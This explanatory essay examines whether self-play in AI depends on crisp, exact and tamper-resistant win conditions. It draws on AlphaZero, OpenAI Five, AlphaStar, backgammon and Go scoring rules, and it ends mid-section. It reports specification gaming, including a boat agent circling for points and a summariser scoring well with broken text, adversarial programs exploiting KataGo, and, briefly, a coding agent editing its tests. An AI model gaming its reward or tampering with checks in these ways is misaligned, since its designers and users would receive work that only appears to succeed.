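# Whether self-play's success depends on crisply specified win conditions

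## Self-play and the reward it learns from

Self-play is a method of training a computer program with copies of itself. The copies may be current or past versions, and they usually serve as opponents, though they can also act as partners or set tasks. The best-known programs trained this way are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017. Both started from random moves, without any record of human play, and reached superhuman strength at Go. AlphaZero did the same at chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In such systems, the result of the finished game is usually the only measure of good play. A common explanation for self-play's success is that games have exact results, which a computer can determine from the final board. On this view, self-play has little to offer where no such result exists. Judging that explanation requires understanding what a reward is and how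 a program learns good moves from a win or a loss.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces self-play to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned in part by matching an "alpha" side against a "beta" side. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a backgammon program against itself until it played at the level of human experts. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without them, and AlphaZero applied the same approach to other games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

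### Rewards, and a boat that went in circles

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely. An episode is one complete run, such as a game of chess. Nobody tells the agent which actions were right, so the designer must express the goal through the reward.

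Reward engineering is the work of designing and tuning an agent's numerical reward. Chess requires very little of it, since a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Quanta Magazine points out that the reward for a self-driving car would have to cover prompt delivery of the passenger, every traffic law and the value of human life under uncertainty. A related practice, reward shaping, addresses infrequent rewards by adding smaller ones along the way. Without them, an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never happen to reach the end.

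Both practices can go wrong in the same way. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent instead learned to turn in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human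 players.

Krakovna and colleagues read this as a failure of shaping. The targets worked as intermediate rewards, and such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that the agent is rewarded only for the change in some measure of progress, so a loop back to the starting point earns nothing. The same case shows the weakness of a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers train on in place of the quality they want. The CoastRunners score was precisely defined and the game computed it correctly every time, but it didn't measure what the designers wanted.

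A reward only for winning the race would have closed the lagoon loophole, but a beginner, who never wins, would have had no reward to learn from. Self-play offers a way around this problem, and AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example.

### The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The system is built around one neural network, which takes in a board position and the recent history of the game. It outputs **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a single number that predicts who will win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

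The program then plays a game against itself. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a form of look-ahead that grows a tree of possible continuations. Each of 1,600 simulations walks down the tree from the current position, choosing at every step the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average forecast over the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the network gave the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, so the bonus favors moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. The search takes about 0.4 seconds. The program then converts the visit counts into probabilities **π** and draws its move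 from them. These probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do, and the method depends on this improvement.

The game ends when both sides pass, when one side's prospects fall below a threshold for resigning, or after 722 moves. A fixed win condition, the rule that turns a finished episode into a result, then gives *z* = +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. For each position in the game the program stores the position, the search probabilities **π** and the result *z* from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the quantity

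*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which produces better games on which to train the network further.

In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network began generating the self-play games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best version so far. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) present in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, has no such test and always plays with the latest weights. It also allows draws, which count as *z* = 0. AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games, after which it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee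 Sedol. AlphaZero's chess run took nine hours and 44 million games on 5,000 specialised chips, and the trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

How much did people put in? Silver and colleagues give an inventory for AlphaGo Zero, which they describe as the items one would have to replace for the program to learn a different game:

1. The rules of Go, complete and without error. They supply the legal moves in each position, the position that follows from each move and the conditions that end a game. The search relies on them to look ahead and to score any finished game it reaches.
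2. A scoring procedure (Tromp-Taylor scoring) that works on any final board, including boards that human players would regard as unfinished.
3. The shape of the board. The input is a 19 × 19 image, which suits a network built for grids.
4. The symmetries of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, and neither does swapping the colours, apart from the points White receives for moving second.

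AlphaZero's list is slightly different. Chess and shogi lack these symmetries, so DeepMind dropped them. It added a limit on game length, beyond which a chess or shogi game counts as a draw, and it scaled the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves according to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Both lists omit some human work. The network's design came from image recognition, and DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for strength in self-play. None of this engineering went into describing a good position.

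Stockfish at the time evaluated chess positions using handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a tuned weight. It also had an opening book and tables of solved endgames. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, had to learn all such judgements for Go. DeepMind did not even forbid it to fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, though every earlier program had ruled out that blunder. The program discovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favoured variations that were previously unknown. Surprisingly, it learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn, only late in training.

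The rules still contributed much of the program's strength after training, because its search used them to work out the positions that possible moves would lead to. The network from the longer, 40-day run had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning.

### Why one result per game is enough

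A game of Go can last hundreds of moves, but its result is either a win or a loss, which is at most one bit of information. The 4.9 million games of the three-day run therefore yielded at most about 600 kilobytes of results. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the same situation in language model training, where a model may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens (fragments of words) before receiving a single reward, often just success or failure.

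Self-play's success depends partly on how the training loop uses each game's result. The result becomes a training target for every position in the game, and the search turns the network's forecasts into guidance on every possible move. The network learns those forecasts from the results, so success also depends on how informative each result is, which depends on the opponent.

Code a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let *p* be the agent's probability of winning. The average result is then *p*, and the variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

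*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Against an equal opponent, *p* is 0.5 and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.25. Against an opponent who wins 99 games in 100, *p* is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0099. The equal opponent gives about 25 times as much variation to learn from. *No Regrets* (2024) offers a more intuitive reading of *p*(1 − *p*), in which learning requires both a chance of a success to learn from (*p*) and room for improvement (1 − *p*).

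Variation in results matters because many training methods compare each result with the average and reinforce what the agent did in the better episodes. If every result in a batch is the same, there is no difference to reinforce and the agent learns nothing from the batch. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of this happening in a batch of *G* attempts as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For batches of eight, the probability is less than 1 percent when *p* is 0.5 and 92 percent when *p* is 0.01. AlphaGo Zero uses a different kind of update, but similar reasoning applies. If a beginner played only champions, it would learn to predict a loss from every position, and its search could not rank moves using identical predictions.

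Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* that, when the reward comes only at the end and under some assumptions about correlations within an episode, the improvement from one small training step cannot exceed the variance of the reward times a further factor. This is an upper bound, so high variance alone does not guarantee progress. Their experiments, on language models that solve mathematics problems without an opponent, suggest that the bound matters in practice. Training that favoured problems with high *p*(1 − *p*) matched the best result of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished about two percentage points higher. The factor of 25 should not be taken as an exact ratio of learning speeds, however. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives, for one common algorithm under noiseless rewards, a speed proportional to [*p*(1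 − *p*)]^(3/2), which would make the ratio nearer 127. Both analyses put the best value of *p* at or near one half.

People normally have to work to keep *p* there. Foster and colleagues write of millions of pounds spent on new sets of problems at the right difficulty for the latest language models. Self-play avoids that expense because the learner plays a copy of itself. The two copies are equally strong whether the network moves at random or plays at a superhuman level, and in Go one of them has to win even when both move at random. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, so no designer has to find a stronger one. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, call this a "natural curriculum".

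The more general term is autocurriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard problems that arises from the learning agents themselves. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain it with a solitaire version of Go, in which a lone player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones around the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing more to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game has occupied people for millennia, because every improvement on one side sets a new problem for the other. Other contests, such as the hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), can produce the same effect.

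Even between equal opponents, results vary less when more games are drawn. If equal players draw a fraction *d* of their games and a draw counts as half a win, the variance of the result falls from 0.25 to (1 − *d*)/4. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 72 of their 100 games, and at that rate the variance for two equal players would be 0.07.

A harder case is a contest that beginners cannot finish at all. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated bodies to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks, with a reward of +1000 for the winner and −1000 for the loser. A humanoid that cannot yet stand will practically never score a goal by accident, so the team used reward shaping. For the first 10 to 15 percent of training, the agents also earned rewards at every step for behaviour such as standing and moving forward, which the team gradually reduced to zero. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, the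 researchers adapted an existing walking reward for the sumo wrestlers by removing the term for speed and adding a penalty for distance from the centre of the ring. In the penalty shoot-out, some additional rewards remained throughout training. A successful goalkeeper earned an extra 500 for having touched the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because the defending had looked less realistic when winning was the only reward.

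## The argument that self-play works because games can be won

The extra rewards for standing up and touching the ball fit poorly with the explanation that self-play works because games have exact results. Several researchers have proposed versions of that explanation, but they disagree about which feature of games matters.

### Versions of the argument

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an early version of this argument in the blog post *AlphaGo, in context* (2017). He listed the features of Go that made it convenient for the methods of the time. Go has no element of chance, both players see the whole board, the moves are discrete, and a game lasts only about 200 moves. The rules act as a perfect simulator, a program that computes what happens after each action. Evaluation is clear and fast, which allows a lot of trial and error. The last item was the large number of human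 games AlphaGo had learned from. Within five months, AlphaGo Zero had shown that those games were unnecessary. Other items on the list are doubtful too. Poker has both chance and hidden cards, yet *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it among self-play's successes.

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, lists features common among the successes of reinforcement learning with neural networks. They include nearly unlimited experience, a simplified version of the problem, a way to use self-play, and a "learnable, ungameable reward", such as the result of a two-player game. Irpan adds that none of these is required, though having more of them is better. Self-play and the clean reward are separate items on the list, and one of his examples, neural architecture search, has the reward without self-play. In that case, a program proposes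 designs for neural networks and is rewarded according to each network's accuracy after training. It found a state-of-the-art design after 12,800 attempts.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that games are "a very, very unusual thing". He was concerned about the objective. Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to engage people on Twitter, and according to Domingos, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do so. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Chelsea Finn, who was then using AI to control robot arms at Berkeley, pointed to simulation instead. She said all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm can learn basic physics in a simulator, but the simulator misses the details of touch that matter for screwing on a bottle cap.

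A more general claim, which Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, put forward in 2025, concerns how easily one can check a solution. Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He names five helpful properties:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
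- the checks can rank solutions, not merely pass or fail them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and tests solutions to problems such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve needs a scoring rule but no opponent, and Wei does not discuss self-play.

Go has Wei's first four properties when the task is to check a finished game, but there is no quick way to check how good a way of playing is. A win is evidence only that one player did better than the other in that game, and a beginner's win over another beginner is poor evidence of skill. Although the result is exact, it only compares the two players, so self-play needs opponents that keep improving to produce absolute strength.

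Karpathy has since moved close to Wei's position. In a November 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, he writes that an AI system can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient and "rewardable", meaning that the system can start again, make many attempts and receive a score for each. He also said on a podcast that language models have no equivalent of self-play, and asked why one model could not invent problems for another to solve. The investment firm Amplify Partners, which quotes the remark, points to early academic attempts at this, though none at industrial scale.

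Noam Brown, who co-created the poker program Libratus and now works at OpenAI, thinks self-play's success depends on the number of players and how their interests relate. In a 2025 remark quoted by Amplify Partners, he said that self-play works for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss, but is "so much harder to use in real world domains". He explained in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), that self-play in these games converges to a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent, which is clearly what people want in chess and Go. If one model instead sets mathematics problems and another solves them, the setter can win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers. This is hard for a language model, and a computer can check the answer instantly, but practising it brings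 little progress in mathematics.

Changing the setter's reward does not easily fix this. Brown points out that a setter rewarded whenever the solver fails will pose impossible problems. If the setter is instead rewarded when the solver succeeds half the time, it can flip a coin and ask which side came up, which maximizes the variance in results but teaches the solver nothing. Huang's *Lecture 06* (2025), notes on a talk Brown gave at Berkeley, records his view that people's intuitions about self-play are "overfit" to games like Go and chess.

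### The argument as a list of premises

Taken together, these versions give an argument with five premises about games, one about other tasks, and a conclusion:

1. A computer can determine the exact result of every finished game.
2. A player cannot obtain a winning result by any means other than winning.
3. Winning is what the designer wants.
4. Games are cheap to simulate, so a program can play millions of them.
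5. The opponent supplies the curriculum, because it improves along with the learner.
6. Real tasks lack exact results, protection against gaming, a match between result and purpose, and cheap simulation.
7. Therefore self-play will not carry over to real tasks.

No one quoted above defends the whole list. Domingos is mainly concerned with the match between result and purpose, and Finn with simulation. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, described the opponent's role to Quanta Magazine: whenever a player discovers something, "your opponent immediately uses it against you". Irpan's intuition is that two agents push each other forward only while they learn at the same pace. If one gets far ahead, it exploits the other's weaknesses and learns little that would help against anyone else. A copy of the learner automatically keeps pace, but an agent with a different role may not.

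It is easy to confuse an exact result with a wanted one. Irpan describes a Salesforce team that trained a program to summarise text, using as its reward ROUGE, an automatic measure that gives an exact number for the quality of any summary. The program scored highest of the models the team compared but wrote broken fragments of sentences, and the team chose a different model.

In board games, self-play seems to produce exactly what the designers want, largely because they want a program that wins. The match is weaker in poker. Brown told Latent Space that a player who can't lose on average wins less money from a weak opponent than a player who adapts to that opponent's mistakes. The rules of poker do not determine which of the two a designer should want. Developers chose the unbeatable strategy, which Brown remarks is "conveniently" what self-play produces. If they had tried to maximise winnings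 against amateurs, self-play might look less suited to poker.

The sixth premise is too broad. A proof checker can verify a formal mathematical proof, and a computer can run a program against tests, both quickly and with little compute. Some problems in natural science also resemble games. Quanta Magazine mentions Foldit, an online game in which people fold proteins and are scored on the stability of the result, and suggests that a machine might train in a similar way. DeepMind's AlphaFold later made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures, but it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined. A task with game-like features may therefore still be easier to solve by another method.

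### Sufficient or necessary?

Here, a win condition is crisp if it is exact, cannot be gamed and captures what the designer wants. The claim that self-play works because games have crisp win conditions could mean that such a condition is sufficient for self-play to produce a strong player, or that it is necessary.

The conclusion about real tasks follows only if crisp win conditions are necessary for self-play to succeed, not just sufficient. They could fully explain its success in Go while something else, such as a reliable judge, made it succeed elsewhere. People who conclude that self-play is only for games because games have exact results have assumed necessity without arguing for it.

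The two readings also require different evidence. A single game could refute sufficiency if it had a crisp win condition and a simulator that takes little compute to run, yet self-play with plenty of computing power still produced a weak or exploitable player. Wei comes close to asserting sufficiency when he predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The words "possible to solve" make the prediction hard to refute, since a defender can always blame a failure on the task. But Wei also gives a rough deadline, since he expects any solvable problem with all five of his properties to be solved within the next few years.

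To refute the claim that self-play needs a crisp win condition, researchers would have to show it succeeding at a task without one, such as a task scored by the opinion of a person or model. They would need evidence of success from outside the training score, because a program could raise that score merely by learning to please the judge. They would also have to define "crisp" in advance. A model that rates essays from 1 to 10 always returns an exact number, so a defender of the claim could otherwise call any successful judge a crisp win condition after the fact.

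Brown disputes the related claim that AI models can succeed only where answers are easy to verify. When Latent Space asked him about it, he pointed to OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes research reports. No simple test identifies the best possible report, but people can tell a good one from a mediocre one, and he considers that enough to improve the model. If he is right, reinforcement learning can work without easy verification. The example does not settle whether self-play can, because, as Brown says in the same interview, language models had not yet gone through the self-play stage that took AlphaGo far beyond human level.

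Irpan makes a weaker claim than either reading, since he holds only that each favourable property helps. One counterexample cannot refute a claim of that kind. Testing it requires changing one property while holding the rest fixed. Suppose a team trained the same Go program several times but reversed the recorded result in a random fraction *ε* of the games. A position with a true average result of *v* would then have an average recorded result of

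(1 − *ε*)*v* + *ε*(−*v*) = (1 − 2*ε*)*v*.

If one game result in ten were reversed at random, every forecast would shrink to 0.8 of its proper value, but better positions would still have higher forecasts than worse ones. The program would need more games, but it would still learn to prefer the better positions. A scoring rule that systematically favoured some irrelevant feature of the board would be far more harmful, because additional games would only teach the program to pursue that feature. This suggests that random errors in the result matter less than a mismatch between the result and what the designer wants.

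The best-known successes provide no way to separate the premises like this. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* lists Go, chess, poker and complex video games. All of them combine a definite result with a working simulator and an opponent, so the list alone doesn't show which feature mattered most.

### How much reward engineering the famous systems needed

AlphaZero needed no reward engineering because it learned from wins and losses alone. People who make the argument often claim this of the famous self-play systems in general, but it is not true of several others. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five programs that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent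 reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presents AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster, the top rank in the war game StarCraft II, under limits on how fast it could act. The table compares both systems with AlphaZero and with the sumo wrestlers of Bansal and colleagues.

| System | Reward for the result | Added rewards or human data | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
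| AlphaZero | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | None | The exact rules of the game, which the program also uses to look ahead |
| OpenAI Five | +5 for a win | Rewards with hand-set weights for gold, experience, health, destroyed buildings and other events | Dota 2 itself, with a reduced choice of characters |
| AlphaStar | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Initial training on human games; extra rewards for following human strategies; a penalty for straying from human-like play | StarCraft II itself |
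| Sumo wrestlers | +1000 for the winner, −1000 for the loser | Rewards for standing and staying near the centre of the ring, which faded out early in training | MuJoCo, a physics simulator |

OpenAI Five needed the most reward engineering of the four. Team members who knew Dota 2 chose which events to reward and how much weight to give each. Killing an enemy character, for example, carried a reward of −0.6, because the gold and experience from the kill already earned a large reward and the designers wanted to reduce the total. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each player's. Without this step, both teams could have raised their rewards together, for instance by collecting gold in peace, and self-play would have lost some of its competitive pressure. Dota 2 has an exact win condition, but the added rewards brought back a risk of specification gaming that a reward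 for winning alone would have avoided.

OpenAI reported a partial test of whether the added rewards were necessary in its 2018 announcement of OpenAI Five. The company had previously built a program for one-on-one Dota 2 using shaped rewards, and it trained another version with a reward only for winning or losing. This version learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, with a TrueSkill rating of 70, against 90 for the best one-on-one program. Rewarding only wins and losses was therefore enough for the program to learn a good deal, at least in the simpler game. The test does not show whether a longer run would have closed the gap.

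People had also made the one-on-one game easier to learn in ways that do not appear in the reward. Irpan notes that the program played only the early part of the game, always with the same character on both sides, and followed fixed instructions about which items to buy. He considers such simplification sensible research practice, but it still builds in human knowledge about the task.

AlphaStar also relied on people, but largely to help it find and keep a variety of plausible strategies, since the game already determined who had won. A player making random moves in StarCraft II will almost never build a working economy and army, so DeepMind first trained the program to imitate human players. During self-play, it earned additional rewards for following the order in which a human player had constructed buildings and units. In DeepMind's tests, removing the human data made the program much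 weaker.

All four systems played games with a clear final result, but the designers of three of them did not rely on that result alone. Irpan's phrase "learnable, ungameable reward" combines two properties that can conflict. In the boat race, the agent could exploit the targets, but a beginner could not have learned if only winning had been rewarded. AlphaZero avoided this trade-off because even random play in a board game produces wins and losses.

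### Backgammon and a rival explanation

Backgammon provides an older challenge to the argument. Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, used temporal-difference learning, a method that adjusts the forecast for each position towards the forecast for the next one and, at the end, towards the actual result. Its success in the early 1990s encouraged others to try the method on games such as chess and Go, but they had less success, even though those games have outcomes just as exact as backgammon's.

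In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair suggested that TD-Gammon owed much of its success to the dynamics of backgammon and to the way self-play matched the learner with an improving opponent. To test this, they replaced temporal-difference learning with hill-climbing, a very simple method that makes small random changes and keeps those that seem to help.

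Pollack and Blair's champion was a neural network of about 4,000 weights, all initially zero. In each round they added a little random noise to the weights to create a challenger, and the two networks played a handful of games. They played these in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the sides swapped, to reduce the influence of luck. If the challenger won clearly enough, Pollack and Blair moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's. They repeated this about 100,000 times. The final network won roughly 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a competent program that Tesauro had released as a benchmark.

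The experiment showed that self-play could produce a respectable backgammon player even with a crude learning method. Pollack and Blair credited several features of the game. The dice lead players into a wide variety of positions, so two similar networks cannot keep repeating the same few lines of play. The pieces generally move towards home, so even games between poor players end, and a player who is behind often keeps a real chance of winning until late in the game. They argued that these features make self-play less likely to get stuck with two mediocre players under no pressure to improve. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero needed other sources of variety, including random noise that DeepMind added to its search.

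Tesauro disputed how much the experiment explained. In a reply in the same journal, he reported that his own 1992 networks did substantially better against Pubeval than the hill-climbing network did. He suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a simple approximation to good play, treating the value of a position as roughly a weighted sum of its features and missing how those features interact. On this evidence, the dynamics of backgammon can account for a competent player, but one as strong as TD-Gammon also needed a good learning algorithm.

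Exact results cannot explain why self-play succeeded in backgammon two decades before it did in Go, because the result of a Go game was just as exact in 1998 as in 2017. By 2017, DeepMind had added a much larger network, a search that improved on the network's own moves, and enough computing power to play millions of games.

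## Exactness, completeness and tamper resistance in win conditions

A Go game has an exact result only under some versions of the rules. Two people at a Go club end their game by agreeing which stones are as good as captured, and a computer cannot work out that agreement from the board alone. The word "crisp" hides differences like this one, because it combines three properties that can come apart:

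- A win condition is exact if a computer can always determine the result of a finished episode.
- It is complete if the result captures everything the designer wants.
- It is tamper-resistant if the agent cannot alter how the computer determines the result.

Irpan's word "ungameable" covers both completeness and tamper resistance. An agent can game an incomplete win condition without touching the scorer, as the boat did when it circled the lagoon. An agent that can alter the scorer can game even a complete win condition. For example, a coding agent might pass an incomplete set of tests with an incorrect program, or it might edit the tests if it has write access.

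### Agreeing on a score and computing one

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. By then each side usually has a few stones stranded in the other's territory. Players call these stones dead because the opponent could capture them, though doing so would take several moves and both players already know the outcome. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one player proposes ending the game and the other agrees. They then decide together which stones are dead, and keep playing if they disagree.

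This procedure gives players the result they want, and neither can change it without the other's consent. But it isn't exact, because it relies on both players being able to judge a position. A program that starts from random moves can't do that, so it could not score its own first games this way. Under Japanese rules, a long cycle of repeated positions can also leave a game with no result, as Bill Taylor points out in his notes to *The game of Go*, John Tromp's web page on the rules he and Taylor wrote.

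Tromp-Taylor rules, which AlphaGo Zero used for scoring, require no judgement from players or a referee. A move may not recreate an earlier position, and the game ends after two consecutive passes. Each player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of adjacent empty points connects it to a stone of that colour.

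The two methods can give different scores for the same board. *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a teaching note from the University of Alberta, uses a board of only six points:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | White | Black | empty |
| **1** | empty | Black | empty |

Suppose both players pass here. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, Black scores 4, for two stones and the two empty points in column c. White scores 1, for the stone at a2, because the empty point a1 touches both colours and counts for neither player. If the players instead agree that the white stone is dead, they remove it. All four empty points then belong to Black, who wins 6 to 0.

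Black wins either way, but the example leaves out komi, the points White receives for moving second. With a komi of 4.5, White would win 5.5 to 4 under Tromp-Taylor rules and lose 6 to 4.5 by agreement. Black can avoid the problem by playing at a1 before passing, which captures the white stone and leaves Black with three stones and three empty points, again totalling 6. The difference between the methods therefore matters only when a player passes too early. Tromp's page includes a shortcut for people, who may agree on the dead stones after two passes, and the board is scored as it stands only after four.

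### A technical win against KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Its training loop resembled KataGo's, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights against an early, weaker KataGo and moved on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass.

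The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against the latest KataGo network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet human amateurs beat it easily, because it relies on a trick described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes first, making the same mistake as Black in the six-point example. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Its corner counts, but the stray stones prevent KataGo's much larger area from counting for either player.

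Go players who discussed the result in an online thread titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* argued that KataGo had correctly treated the stray stones as dead and had won under any rules that people use. One commenter said he could just as well invent a rule that five stones in a row wins, and then beat KataGo at that. On this view, the adversary had only exploited an artefact of the scoring.

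A co-author replied in the thread that KataGo had trained under these rules. Its network learns to play under many rule sets and receives the current one as input. KataGo's version of Tromp-Taylor makes one exception: it ignores enemy stones in areas so secure that the stones could not live even if their owner made any number of moves in a row. The areas in the disputed games were not that secure, so KataGo would not have won under any version of this scoring it had ever supported. Wang and colleagues also switched off the settings that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. A little search is enough for KataGo to recognise that passing would lose. The trick still worked 88 percent of the time when KataGo used eight search simulations per move, but according to the website, that is near the most search this adversary can exploit.

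At least one critic checked the rules and withdrew the objection. Another commenter accepted the facts but did not think they revealed a problem. Positions like these might be so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to learn about them, and search is meant to correct the network's initial output. Rarity is plausible, since Wu estimated that these rules accounted for between a few percent and 20 percent of the training data, depending on which minor variations one includes.

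The critics were right that Tromp-Taylor scoring departs from what people mean by winning at Go, which makes it incomplete for anyone who wants a program that plays as people do. The researchers were also right that KataGo failed by the standard it had trained on. Making the result exact had created a small gap in completeness, which the adversary exploited.

### A second attack under any rules

Wang and colleagues then removed this technicality by barring KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this protected version. When they repeated the training, a second adversary learned a different strategy. It induces KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move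 before it loses the ring.

This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which the team estimates makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Removing the protection made little difference, since the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the ordinary program. Even with ten million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games.

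KataGo's stones do leave the board here, so the objection about dead stones doesn't apply. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing on a public server without computer assistance, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one later network using light search. But after further training, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network, which this time used 4,096 simulations per move. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three stronger defences: more training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker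 and defender each adapted to the other, and a different type of neural network. All three versions remained vulnerable to attacks with ring-shaped groups. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR AI, adds that the defences did make attacks harder to find, since the new ones took more computing than attacking the undefended program.

In these games the result was exact, human scorers would have agreed with it, and the adversary could not alter the score. The flaw was in what KataGo had learned. By the test proposed earlier, this counts against the claim that a crisp win condition is enough for self-play to succeed, because KataGo remained exploitable despite having such a condition and a great deal of computing power.

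### Slack moves and the margin of victory

Whether a win condition is complete depends on what the designer wants. AlphaGo received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, so once it was nearly certain to win, any move that preserved the win was as good as any other. Commentators called one of its moves "slack", according to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a board game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges. Similarly, the Hex program could have won at once in one position but played elsewhere, because its estimate for every available move was above 0.99.

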